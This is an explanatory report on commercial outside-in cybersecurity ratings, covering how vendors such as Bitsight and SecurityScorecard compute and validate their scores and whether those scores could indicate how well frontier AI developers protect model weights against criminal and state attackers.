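# Outside-in cybersecurity ratings and whether they could judge the security of AI developers

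## What outside-in security ratings are and why AI developers raise a harder case

A security rating is a score or grade for an organization's cybersecurity, which a commercial company computes mainly from what it can observe over the internet. The rating company checks, for instance, whether an organization's websites use up-to-date encryption, whether its machines send spam or contact known malware servers, and how fast it installs software updates. This is called outside-in assessment, and the organization does not have to cooperate or even know about it. The alternative is inside evidence, such as audits, logs, interviews and authorized attack tests, which an assessor can gather only with the organization's consent.

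Buyers want to know an organization's security posture, meaning how well it prevents, detects and recovers from attacks. Nobody can measure this directly, even from inside the organization. A rating is a proxy for it, and is useful only to the extent that it predicts what later happens to the organization.

### Who buys ratings, and why they appeared

The typical buyer of a security rating is worried about another company's security. A bank that gives its staff records to a payroll firm risks the firm losing them, and a large bank has many suppliers. It can send each supplier a questionnaire, but then it depends on the supplier's word, and a supplier with poor security may not know how poor it is. It can ask for an audit, but an audit takes time and money and describes the supplier only during the week of the visit. Neither method makes it easy to compare suppliers. Bitsight, which started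 the ratings market, presents its product as the replacement for "self-reported controls and point-in-time assessments". Bitsight has a commercial interest in saying so, but its complaint about these methods is fair.

Stephen Boyer and Nagarjuna Venna founded Bitsight in 2011 to build a global system of cybersecurity ratings, Boyer recalls in *Celebrating 10 Years of Bitsight*. The company raised its first $24 million in 2013 and launched a product for insurers in 2014. Aleksandr Yampolskiy and Sam Kassoumeh founded its main rival, SecurityScorecard, in 2013. SecurityScorecard now continuously rates more than 12 million companies, according to *SecurityScorecard*, a page published by its investor Intel Capital. UpGuard, RiskRecon and Panorays sell competing ratings, and when the market research firm Forrester (2024) reviewed the field, it named ten vendors as the ones that mattered.

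Checking suppliers is still a central use. Insurers also consult the ratings when pricing cyber insurance, and companies consult them before a merger or to monitor their own defenses. Investors began using the ratings later. IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* (2019) describes how the financial data firm worked with Bitsight to turn them into 35 indicators for picking stocks, which it called a novel application at the time.

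Security ratings are commonly given as numbers or letter grades. Bitsight issues a daily number between 250 and 900, with higher numbers for better security, and divides the range into basic (250 to 639), intermediate (640 to 739) and advanced (740 to 900) bands. Other companies give letter grades from A to F. UpGuard gives both a letter and a number from 0 to 950. Its public report on Bitsight's website, for example, shows an A and a score of 869, with 9 of 70 external checks failing.

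Among the large listed companies that IHS Markit followed from 2014 to 2019, the average North American score moved between 637 and 674, around the border between basic and intermediate. Technology and telecommunications firms scored worst in most regions, which IHS Markit attributed partly to the fact that companies hosting services for others are exposed to whatever their customers do. Big companies also scored lower than small ones. An AI developer that serves millions of outside users might therefore get a mediocre score that has little to do with how well it protects its secrets.

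The founders of the market modeled security ratings on credit ratings, and sellers still compare the two. BSI's *BitSight Security Ratings* likens checking a vendor's security to looking up a customer's credit rating. But credit ratings are easier to check against outcomes. A default is a dated event that the lender can hardly miss, so a credit agency can count how many borrowers in each grade failed to pay. An intrusion can stay hidden for years, and a company that discovers one may have reasons to keep quiet. Forrester's analysts consider a security rating a score built from indicators that correlate with risk, not a quantitative measure of risk, and note that it gives neither the probability of an attack nor the size of the loss. They also report that customers have long distrusted the products because of poorly explained scoring and inaccurate findings. Turning a score of 700 into a probability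 of a breach requires comparing past scores with recorded breaches, which is called calibration.

### What an AI developer has to protect

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. Like any technology firm, it has customer data and trade secrets, but its most unusual possession is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

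*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, focuses on the weights partly because they are expensive to produce. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model costs an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's basic design, which it may be possible to work out from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the restrictions and monitoring that the developer applies to paying customers, and the developer cannot revoke the stolen copy. By 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

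The weights do have features that help the defender. They fill terabytes of storage, so copying them out takes time and may show up on a network monitor, and most staff can do their work without reading the full file. But the developer has to keep its models online for customers around the clock, which limits how far it can isolate them from outside networks.

AI developers also have more to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to the techniques and design know-how behind the models. These are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. Even a perfect network defense would not stop a competitor from copying part of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation.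 *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accuse China-based AI companies of doing this to American models.

AI developers also face the risk of sabotage. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed in June that the law should treat both theft of a model's weights and malicious tampering with them as critical safety incidents. Sabotage could also be physical. According to a report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, relatively cheap attacks could put today's top AI datacenters out of action for months.

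### Criminals, states and RAND's five levels

Most criminals can choose their victims. A gang that knows how to exploit a particular software flaw can search the internet for machines that have it, attack whichever it finds, and move on if one company proves difficult. A company is much safer from such attackers if it is less exposed than others, so a score that ranks companies by their visible weaknesses plausibly relates to which ones get attacked.

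A state attacker (an intelligence service, a military unit or a group working for one) may want the weights of one particular model. No other victim has them, so the attacker has reason to persist. RAND describes dedicated teams that tailor their research to a single target and can use bribery, extortion or planted employees as well as hacking. Such teams also reuse tools their governments have already paid for. Security is often estimated by adding up what an attack would cost from scratch, which can overstate the cost to a state. A browser flaw that costs an outsider $500,000 to buy or develop may cost a state service very little to use again. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports on how developers are recruiting in response, and cites the head of the intelligence company Strider, who says foreign spies now target big technology companies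 the way they target countries.

To give developers and governments a shared vocabulary, RAND sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system is at a given level if it can likely stop attacks in the matching category. The levels are cumulative, and each has a benchmark, a list of the measures RAND considers the minimum.

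| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples from RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random (OC1) | Multifactor authentication, access logs, fairly regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights stored only on servers, managed encryption keys, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying, an insider threat program, attack tests by an elite external team |
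| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | A completely isolated network |

The categories describe operations, so one intelligence service can appear in more than one row. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but carry out OC5 operations infrequently. "Secure against states" can therefore mean secure against OC4 operations or against OC5 operations, depending on how badly the state wants what the company has.

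RAND based its levels on expert judgment. Its researchers interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and had experts estimate how feasible each of 38 methods of attack would be for each category of attacker. The researchers then assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level at which the attack it guards against becomes feasible, and adjusted the result in further rounds of consultation. The experts agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers but much less about OC4 and OC5, so the framework is least certain for the categories that include states. RAND also warned that judging whether a real system meets a level is difficult and even controversial, and that its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A statement that a company "is at SL3" is therefore an opinion on which competent assessors could differ.

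RAND's scale covers only theft and copying of weights, not attacks on a model's integrity and availability, so a high level does not by itself show that a developer is safe from sabotage. From SL3 upward, few of the measures RAND lists would leave any trace on the public internet.

The 2024 definitions are still the common reference point. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined a parallel set of five levels for algorithmic insights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, also from 2026, is a first attempt to turn the top 2024 level into detailed requirements for AI datacenters. Sella Nevo, who led the original RAND work, calls for a national sprint to reach that level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

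### The levels that developers have reached

AI developers publish little about how secure they are, and what they do publish is hard to compare. In 2025 Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2 security. xAI claimed protection against a motivated attacker without state backing, and OpenAI did not name a level.

Anthropic's own scale, set out in its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), ties safeguards to the abilities of its models. Its ASL-3 standard does not correspond to RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. The two differ most over employees. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats. Anthropic's standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but in May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Its report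 on the release describes the security measures as protection against non-state threats.

The most recent grades come from outside security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, which the *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies are at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said that neither is fully at that level. Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems.

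The objection matters because it means that the grade was itself an outside-in assessment, though of a different kind from a commercial rating. But it does not refute the main point. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had already said that its current safeguards were not meant to cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet meet that bar. The company and its critics disagree about whether it has reached SL3, but hardly at all about SL4 and SL5.

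*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the U.S. government must treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. A government that accepted this argument would need a way to judge the security of companies it does not run, preferably without relying on their word. Rating companies set out to solve a similar problem for banks and insurers. Whether their methods could help here depends on whether security ratings predict the ordinary breaches that most organizations suffer and, if they do, whether a good score is any evidence of how a developer would fare against a state determined to steal its model weights.

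## How a rating is computed from signals visible on the internet

A rating company turns billions of observations about machines on the internet into one number for each organization. It works out which machines belong to each organization, looks for signs of security problems on them, adjusts for the organization's size, and adds up the results, giving some signs more weight than others. Bitsight and SecurityScorecard both describe these steps publicly, but neither gives enough detail for an outsider to recompute a score.

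### Mapping the footprint

An observation comes with an internet address or a domain name, and the rating company has to find out whose it is. The addresses, domains and services the company attributes to an organization make up that organization's footprint.

*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) describes how Bitsight matched internet addresses to organizations by hand for data from 2015. (Jacobs worked for Bitsight at the time.) A researcher started from the organization's main website, noted its industry and number of employees from public sources, and searched news reports and financial filings to find its wholly owned subsidiaries. The researcher then searched the regional registries, which record who holds each block of addresses, and the routing data that networks exchange to direct traffic. A second researcher checked the result independently. By then Bitsight had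 mapped 1.8 billion addresses, 42% of all addresses in IPv4, the internet's older numbering system.

SecurityScorecard covers 12 million companies, too many to match to their internet addresses by hand, so it uses software. The software draws on registry entries, domain records, certificates and purchased data, assigns each source a confidence level, and accepts a link between a domain and an address if the combined confidence is high enough. Sohval (2024), SecurityScorecard's vice president for data science, calls this process probabilistic in *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology* and cites an independent audit of a random sample of scorecards that found the attribution of internet addresses 94% accurate.

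The effect of a 6% error rate depends on whether security incidents occur at the wrongly attributed addresses. Incidents cluster heavily in a few places, and Edwards and colleagues warn that one wrongly attributed incident could change an organization's assessment. Bitsight (2026) tested corrections to its own maps and found that most did not change the rating, while the rest raised it as often as they lowered it. That should reassure a bank comparing a thousand suppliers, but it is less helpful to someone who needs an accurate rating of one company.

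### Collecting the signals

Rating companies get some signals by scanning. SecurityScorecard contacts all of the roughly 3.9 billion routable IPv4 addresses every ten days, on more than 1,400 ports (numbered entry points, each usually reserved for one kind of service). A server that answers often reveals its software, the software's version, and the encryption methods it accepts. The company can then look up the version in public lists of known flaws. Bitsight rules out penetration testing (trying to break in) and anything else intrusive, so a "vulnerable" server in a rating is one whose software looks vulnerable from outside.

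Mail settings are even easier to check, because anyone can query the DNS records that contain them. An SPF record lists the servers allowed to send mail for a domain, a DKIM record holds a key for checking signatures on messages, and a DMARC policy specifies what receiving servers should do with mail that fails these checks.

Infected machines are detectable because they contact their controllers. Many malicious programs use a formula to generate long lists of domain names, then try them one after another. Researchers who have worked out the formula can register some of the names first and log every machine that connects, a technique known as sinkholing. Rating companies also run decoy machines that attract attacks, check addresses against blocklists of known offenders, and buy data from others. Bitsight uses over 100 sources.

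The table shows what each kind of signal is evidence of and how much weight it has in Bitsight's rating. The weights come from Bitsight's guide to its risk categories and include the July 2026 changes described in *Ratings Algorithm Update (RAU26)* (Conry, 2026).

| Signal | What it shows | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that contact malware servers, send spam or scan others | An actual compromise, so some defense has already failed | 26% |
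| Software with serious known flaws, and slow repair | A weakness itself; slow repair also hints at poor management | 20% |
| Weak encryption settings | A real flaw, but rarely the way in; mostly a hint | 15% |
| Expired or faulty certificates | Mostly a hint | 10% |
| Open ports, such as an exposed database | A weakness if the service is unnecessary or badly protected | 10% |
| Outdated browsers, operating systems and server software; devices calling unintended destinations | A weakness of that machine and a hint about the others | 8.5% |
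| Flaws in web applications | A weakness itself | 5% |
| Missing or faulty mail settings | A narrow weakness: outsiders can forge the company's mail | 3% |
| File sharing over BitTorrent | A hint, and sometimes a direct route for malware | 2.5% |
| Leaked employee passwords | Possibly a way in, if the passwords still work | None |

Much of the rating therefore rests on indirect evidence. SecurityScorecard defends this practice by analogy with car insurance. Drivers with speeding tickets have more accidents, so insurers charge them more, even though the tickets don't cause the accidents. Similarly, a company that lets its certificates expire may also be careless about things that scans can't detect. The analogy is reasonable for a company that ignores its rating, but a company that pays attention to it can remove this sign of carelessness by renewing its certificates, without fixing anything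 else.

Neither Bitsight nor SecurityScorecard counts leaked passwords in its score, even though a working password is more useful to an intruder than an expired certificate. Criminals got into the retailer Target in 2013 with credentials stolen from a heating contractor, as Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues (2021) recount in *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*. Bitsight says it leaves leaked passwords out because many websites never verify the email addresses people sign up with, so a leaked record with a company's domain may not belong to an employee.

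### Comparing the signals with infections

Edwards and colleagues tested whether such signals correlate with actual security problems. They used 3.2 billion measurements from 2015, covering 36,982 organizations, including the whole Fortune 500. Their outcome measure was infection by botnets, networks of hijacked machines under a criminal's control. The security firm Anubis Networks supplied the infection data by monitoring 120 botnets, partly through sinkholes.

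They compared the infections with three classes of signal. For file sharing, they counted the files that each organization's addresses offered on BitTorrent, a system for exchanging films, music and software, and divided by the number of employees. For encryption, they scanned servers about once a month and computed what fraction of each organization's encrypted services had faulty settings and what fraction had faulty certificates. For network services, they sorted 21 common types into risky, neutral and reasonable. They classed Telnet, which sends passwords in plain text, as risky and its encrypted successor, SSH, as reasonable.

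File sharing had by far the strongest correlation with infections per employee, at 0.725, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The other correlations were weak. They were 0.176 for faulty encryption settings, 0.174 for faulty certificates, 0.138 for risky services and -0.151 for reasonable services, which means that organizations with more reasonable services tended to have slightly fewer infections. All of these correlations are statistically significant, but with so many organizations, even weak correlations can be.

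Edwards and colleagues also fitted an equation to all the signals together. It explained about 46% of the variation in infection rates. The part that concerns file sharing is

log(infections per employee) = -5.763 × (1 if no sharing, otherwise 0) + 0.841 × log(files shared per employee) + other terms

where the second term drops out if there is no sharing. From this they conclude that organizations with file sharing have 318 times as many infections per employee, other things being equal. But 318 is the result for an organization that shares one file per employee, and 90% of those that shared anything shared fewer than 0.02. At 0.02 files per employee, the same equation gives a factor of about 12. That is still a large difference. The effects of the other signals were more modest: organizations with no certificate errors had 14% fewer infections than those with errors in a quarter of their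 certificates.

Some results were unexpected. Two-thirds of the organizations had no recorded infections, and these had slightly more faulty encryption settings than the infected ones. When Edwards and colleagues fitted a separate equation for each industry, file sharing was the only factor that mattered in all of them, while encryption errors mattered in only a few. This variation gives reason to doubt ratings that apply one set of weights to every industry.

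Another problem with the study is that it uses the same map of addresses to attribute both the signals and the infections to companies. If Bitsight had mistakenly assigned a company a block of addresses that served private households, the company's recorded file sharing and infections would both rise, though its management would have had nothing to do with either. Edwards and colleagues considered a related concern, that universities and telecommunications firms have many more machines than employees, and replied that the file-sharing effect also appears in other industries. That reply addresses differences between industries but not errors in the addresses assigned to individual organizations. Edwards and colleagues claim only a correlation, and suggest that poor security management causes both the signals and the infections.

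The strongest signal that Edwards and colleagues found now has a weight of only 2.5% in Bitsight's rating. One likely reason is that botnet infections and breaches are different events. Edwards and colleagues also looked at a small set of breaches and found more file sharing and botnet activity among the victims, but they call this work preliminary.

### Allowing for size

Large organizations have more machines and therefore more security problems, so a rating needs to correct for size. Bitsight gives the example of a merger between two equally well-run companies. The new company has the findings of both, so a raw count would lower its rating even though its security is no worse than before.

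SecurityScorecard corrects for footprint size separately for each type of finding. It plots the number of findings against footprint size for all the organizations it rates, and fits a curve that gives the average for each size. A curve is needed because the number of findings does not grow in proportion to the footprint. Each organization then gets a value z for that type of finding: 0 if it has none, 1 if it has the average number for its size, and more than 1 if it has more findings than average.

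It is hard to know how well such corrections work. In IHS Markit's study of listed companies, big companies had lower Bitsight scores than small ones even after the correction. Either the correction was too weak or the big companies really were less secure, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### Choosing the weights

SecurityScorecard used to set its weights by expert judgment. *Applying Machine Learning to Optimize the Correlation of SecurityScorecard Scores* (Sohval, 2022) describes how the company refitted them to past breaches. The company used data on the 99,076 organizations it had scored throughout 2017, 2018 and 2019, and on 2,228 publicly disclosed data breaches for which it had scores from around the time of the breach. Each organization had ten factor scores, for areas such as network security and how quickly it installed updates.

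Sohval used logistic regression to find the weights that best separate breached organizations from the rest. The method turns the weighted sum of the factor scores into a number between 0 and 1, compares it with what happened (1 for a breach, 0 for none), and adjusts the weights step by step to shrink the difference. Without a constraint, it may fit chance patterns in the data. Sohval therefore used regularization, adding a penalty for large changes from the scores that the experts' weights had produced, so the final weights reflect both the experts' judgment and the breach records.

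The weight for up-to-date browsers and operating systems rose from medium to high, while the weights for information leaks and for how quickly organizations install updates fell from medium to low. (Bitsight, which also uses breach records, bases 20% of its rating on the repair of known flaws.) With the old weights, organizations graded F were 5.6 times as likely to suffer a disclosed breach as those graded A. The new weights raised that ratio to 7.7, give or take 0.9.

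Such an improvement is almost guaranteed, because weights nearly always fit the data they came from better than new data, and Sohval describes no separate set of breaches for testing. Some of the scores may also already reflect the intrusion, for instance through traffic from the intruder's malware. Few victims know exactly when a breach began, so Sohval took the midpoint of the reported dates, went back 90 days, and averaged the scores from the four weeks on either side of that point. The ratio of 7.7 is therefore good evidence that scores and breaches are correlated, but weaker evidence that a score gives advance warning.

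SecurityScorecard replaced this method in 2024. According to Sohval's 2024 paper of the same title, the company now weights more than 200 types of measurement individually, rather than through the ten factors. Each weight depends on how strongly the measurement correlated with breaches between 2019 and mid-2023, in a sample of 16,583 breached organizations and an equal number of others with similar footprint sizes. Outdated encryption had the strongest correlations, though it is more a sign of weak security than a way for attackers to get in. The ratio of breach likelihood between F-rated and A-rated organizations rose to 13.8, again measured over the same period used to set the weights.

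Sohval left out breaches caused by employee theft, stolen laptops or accidental disclosure. This is sensible for a score built on internet scans, which could hardly help predict such breaches. But SecurityScorecard therefore fitted its weights without any cases of employee theft, whereas RAND expects protection against malicious insiders from its third level upward.

The weights change over time. According to SecurityScorecard's *What is a scoring recalibration?* (2026), the company raised the severity of attack attempts coming from an organization's own addresses in May 2026. Organizations in the top third for such attempts were 3.0 times as likely to suffer a breach as those in the bottom third. In August, SecurityScorecard lowered the severity of outdated browsers, which had been near the top of the list in 2024. It explained that the finding comes from probabilistic sources and becomes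 less certain as privacy practices improve. A signal can therefore become less useful even if companies' upkeep of their browsers hasn't changed.

### From many signals to one number

SecurityScorecard multiplies each z by its weight, adds up the products, and scales the sum to a range of 0 to 100 by comparing the organization with others of similar size. A newly disclosed breach takes 10% off the score, and the penalty shrinks to zero over 30 days.

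Bitsight instead ranks an organization on each kind of signal against all the others it rates, multiplies these rankings by the weights in the table above, and adds them up. It then converts the sum to its rating scale (in practice 300 to 820), rounds down to the nearest ten, and adjusts for past security incidents. Infections continue to affect the rating for months, with decreasing effect. An open port stops counting once Bitsight confirms that it is closed, or after 60 days if Bitsight can't confirm this.

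This example uses Bitsight's weights, but the company, Larkfield Payroll, and its percentiles are invented. A percentile of 70 means that Larkfield does better than 70% of organizations after the adjustment for size.

| Signal | Percentile | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines (two infections seen) | 20 | 26% | 5.2 |
| Encryption settings and certificates | 70 | 25% | 17.5 |
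| Known flaws and their repair | 50 | 20% | 10.0 |
| Open ports | 30 | 10% | 3.0 |
| Outdated software and insecure devices | 60 | 8.5% | 5.1 |
| Web applications | 60 | 5% | 3.0 |
| Mail settings | 90 | 3% | 2.7 |
| File sharing (none seen) | 80 | 2.5% | 2.0 |
| Total | | 100% | 48.5 |

If the scale were a straight line, 48.5 points out of 100 would give a rating of 300 + 0.485 × 520 = 552, or 550 after rounding. Bitsight's real curve puts most organizations toward the top, so Larkfield's actual rating would probably be somewhat higher. Perfect mail settings would add 0.3 points to the 48.5 and leave the rating at 550. Without the two infections, Larkfield might move to the 80th percentile for compromised machines, which would raise its rating to 630.

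Because Bitsight ranks companies against each other, its ratings stay about the same if a new kind of malware infects machines everywhere. Bitsight intends this, on the grounds that the companies have not become worse at security. But a rank does not show whether even the best companies are secure enough, so an organization could be in the top tenth of Bitsight's list and still fall short of the RAND level it needs.

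### How much evidence a score rests on

Two organizations with the same score may have gone through quite different numbers of checks. Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, studied this with historical records from an unnamed commercial rating platform. They trained a model to imitate the platform's mail security scores, using 5,188 distinct configurations, each a combination of results from up to 40 checks.

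Many checks apply only under certain conditions. For example, the platform can't assess the quality of an organization's DMARC policy if it has none. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model came within 0.8 points of the true score on average when it was given information about which checks applied, and within 1.5 points when it was given only the results. So the platform's formula, though secret, can be approximated closely. But Hanad and colleagues found low scores harder to predict than high ones, and report that low-scoring configurations tended to have fewer applicable checks. They give no figures for this pattern.

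They then removed some of the checks from the model's input. With the 22 most widely applicable checks left, only 2% of its predictions moved by more than two points, but with 18 left, 69% did. This jump is a property of their model and may not exist in the platform's own formula, and mail is only one part of a full rating. Still, a score based on few checks deserves less trust than one based on many, and the score alone doesn't show how many were used.

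### Cloud hosting and shared addresses

The two infections that lowered Larkfield's rating by 80 points might not have been on its own computers. Offices commonly put all their devices behind one public address, so a visitor's infected laptop on the guest network looks the same from outside as an employee's. Sharing an address can also hide infections, because ten infected machines behind it may look like one. Edwards and colleagues therefore treat their infection counts as lower bounds.

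Internet providers, cloud companies and content delivery networks (which serve websites from many locations on behalf of their owners) also reassign addresses among their customers daily or even hourly, according to Sohval, and public records lag behind. A rating company can then blame one customer for what another did. SecurityScorecard scans cloud addresses several times a day for this reason. Rated organizations can dispute such findings, but only if they notice them.

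A larger problem is that a company's footprint can leave out servers it rents. The registries list those servers' addresses under the cloud provider, so heavy use of the cloud may shrink a company's apparent footprint and inflate the provider's, as Edwards and colleagues point out. Bitsight maps mainly the addresses and domains that an organization owns exclusively. It can still recognize a rented server by a domain name, such as a payroll website under Larkfield's own domain, but it may miss a server without a recognizable name. If Larkfield had an unrepaired server of that kind, counting it would lower the company from the 50th to the 20th percentile for known flaws and its rating from 550 to 520. If Bitsight never connected the server with Larkfield, the rating would stay at 550.

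Telecommunications, internet and cloud providers complain that their customers' mistakes can count against them. In January 2024 SecurityScorecard introduced separate ratings for these providers after industry feedback. This makes comparisons among providers fairer, but servers attributed to a provider are still left out of the ratings of the companies that rent them, which may include AI developers that run their models in other firms' data centers.

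Even a perfect map of a company's internet-facing systems would leave out its internal network. Sohval acknowledges that an outside scan generally cannot detect internal safeguards, and concludes that a company with good ones will likely score too low. A company with poor internal safeguards can just as easily score too high. A scan of an AI developer's public servers would give the same result whether ten employees could copy the model weights or a thousand.

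## How far rating companies agree, and how rated organizations respond

Rating companies use different signals and weights even for the systems they can all scan, so two of them might rate the same organization differently. A buyer who sees only one rating cannot tell how much of it depends on the organization and how much on the rating company.

### Four ratings of one university

In *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, Keskin and colleagues compared ratings of their employer, the University at Albany. They invited ten rating companies to assess it. Six wanted a fee first, and the other four supplied reports. Those four were Bitsight, RiskRecon, ComplyScore and the credit-scoring company FICO.

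| Company | Score | Share of the maximum | Company's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 482 out of 850 | 57% | High risk |
| Bitsight | 540 to 570 out of 900 | 60–63% | Basic; bottom 30% of the education sector |
| RiskRecon | 6.8 out of 10 | 68% | Bottom 20% of the education sector |
| ComplyScore | 80 out of 100 | 80% | B |

Keskin and colleagues calculated the percentages by dividing each score by the highest possible one. This is a poor way to compare the scores, because the scales don't all start at zero. Bitsight's starts at 250, so a score of 540 to 570 is 45% to 49% of the way up. The verdicts are more informative, and three of them agree fairly well. RiskRecon's percentage is higher than Bitsight's, but RiskRecon ranked the university slightly lower within its sector.

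ComplyScore is the exception because its B was a preliminary score. It normally grades an organization on a questionnaire and supporting documents, but it issued the B before that work. Even so, ComplyScore criticized the university in its report for web servers and operating systems that seemed to lack updates.

The three companies that agreed on the overall verdict disagreed on some details. Bitsight reported probable botnet infections and spam from the university's machines. RiskRecon gave the university 10 out of 10 for threat intelligence, the category that covers signs of a current compromise, and ComplyScore saw no infections in the previous 12 months. This disagreement is serious because compromised machines count for more in Bitsight's rating than any other kind of signal. Bitsight also reported outdated certificates, while RiskRecon scored the university's web encryption at 8.6,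 above the sector average of 8.2. RiskRecon's main concern was web applications, which it scored at 2.2. FICO based its low score on the worst-performing block of the university's network, where many devices answered probes from outside.

A sample of one organization cannot show whether such disagreements are typical or whether they matter. If FICO's scores were lower than Bitsight's for every organization, a buyer could allow for the difference. It matters more whether two companies would put a hundred suppliers in roughly the same order, and testing that requires scores for many suppliers. A university is also an unusual test case, because thousands of students connect their own devices to its network. Keskin and colleagues call their work a pilot study and ask for a larger one.

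Agreement would not prove that the ratings are right, either, because companies that scan the same public servers have the same blind spots.

Keskin and colleagues recommend getting ratings from more than one company. SecurityScorecard's chief executive gives the same advice in *6 Myths About Cybersecurity Ratings (and 1 Truth)* and points out that lenders consult several credit agencies. But a second rating that contradicts the first is useful only if the buyer knows which company has the better record. The rated organization can also choose which rating to advertise, and the University at Albany, for example, could truthfully have told its partners that it had a B.

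### What the accuracy figures measure

The accuracy figures that rating companies publish often cover only one step in producing a rating. *The Forrester New Wave™* (McKay and Valente, 2021) reviewed seven rating companies and found that many of them measured how often they matched an internet address or other asset to the right organization. SecurityScorecard's figure of 94% measures this. Correct matching is necessary, but a company could match every address correctly and still produce a useless score if the problems it looked for were unrelated to whether an organization gets attacked.

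McKay and Valente also wanted outside experts to check which data the companies choose, how they weight them, and how they train and test their models. They rejected the marketing claim that more data points make a rating more accurate. Their own review was limited to a survey, a two-hour briefing from each company and comments from customers. They judged how well the companies explained and supported their methods, but did not test the scores against events.

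The rating companies' best answer to this criticism is that organizations with low scores have more breaches. But those breaches are mostly ordinary ones, and SecurityScorecard's chief executive does not extend the claim to state attackers. He writes that a nation-state or a determined group of hackers will get into an organization it targets, even one with an A. That is too sweeping, since some state operations surely fail, but the admission goes against his commercial interest.

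### Complaints and disputes

Forrester's *Cybersecurity Risk Ratings Are Here To Stay* reports roughly equal numbers of supporters and critics among the security managers its analysts met. The supporters liked having a simple number that they could monitor continuously. The critics most often complained that a rating company had lowered their score because of assets that weren't theirs or other bad data, and that getting the error corrected was slow and tedious. They also resented that the rating company itself decided whether to correct its mistakes.

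Forrester had not seen any customer reject a supplier specifically because of a poor rating, but it expected suppliers to large companies to have to explain their scores. McKay and Valente report accusations that the rating companies are "playing God" and suggest an industry-wide ombudsman to settle disputes independently and publish the outcomes.

In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, set out principles for fair and accurate security ratings. One is that any organization can "see and challenge their rating irrespective of whether they are a customer". SecurityScorecard cites this principle against the charge that ratings are "pay to play". It says organizations can view their scores, dispute errors and attach documents such as audit reports, all for free. It concedes that attribution is difficult and that its own attributions are sometimes wrong.

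Free access addresses the complaint about money, but the complaint about power remains because SecurityScorecard still judges disputes about its own scores. By 2024 Forrester saw some improvement, with the better rating companies giving rated organizations more control over the data about them.

More control could introduce a new bias. Organizations have much more reason to report a server wrongly counted against them than a neglected server that the rating company has missed. If they reported accordingly, corrections would raise ratings on average. When Bitsight tested corrections to its own maps, ratings fell as often as they rose, which gives no sign of such a bias. But that test covered corrections in general, and organizations might report more selectively if they knew a government would act on their ratings.

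### Experiments with public rankings

Ratings may also change the organizations they describe. The best evidence comes from a series of experiments with rankings of outgoing spam, all involving the economist Andrew Whinston of the University of Texas at Austin. Spam is a useful measure because most of it comes from computers infected without their owners' knowledge. It mainly harms other people, so the owners have little reason to look for it.

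In *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure*, Tang, Linden and colleagues (2013) followed 1,718 networks in eight countries. Each month, they named the worst spammers in the United States, Canada, Belgium and Turkey on a public website, SpamRankings.net. They compiled the same rankings for four similar countries but kept them private. Outgoing spam fell by about 16% in the first group relative to the second. However, they chose the four publicly ranked countries deliberately, and with so few countries, an unrelated event in one of them, such as a police operation against a botnet, could explain part of the difference.

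Tang and Whinston (2020), in *Do Reputational Sanctions Deter Negligence in Information Security Management?*, also compared four countries with rankings to similar countries without them. The rankings named the ten organizations with the most spam in each country. The listed organizations reduced their spam more than unlisted ones, which suggests that embarrassment played a part. Some of the difference may be chance, because an organization that makes the list after an unusually bad month will probably do better the next. Unlisted organizations in the four countries also improved, which Tang and Whinston attribute mainly to greater awareness of the problem.

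*How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) gives firmer evidence, from a randomized experiment on 7,919 American organizations. The researchers put the organizations in groups of three, matched by industry and size (Brooks, *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*). One organization in each group received nothing. The second received a private email with its spam volume, some of the internet addresses responsible, and its rank among its peers. The third received a similar report, with a warning that anyone could look up its results on a public website.

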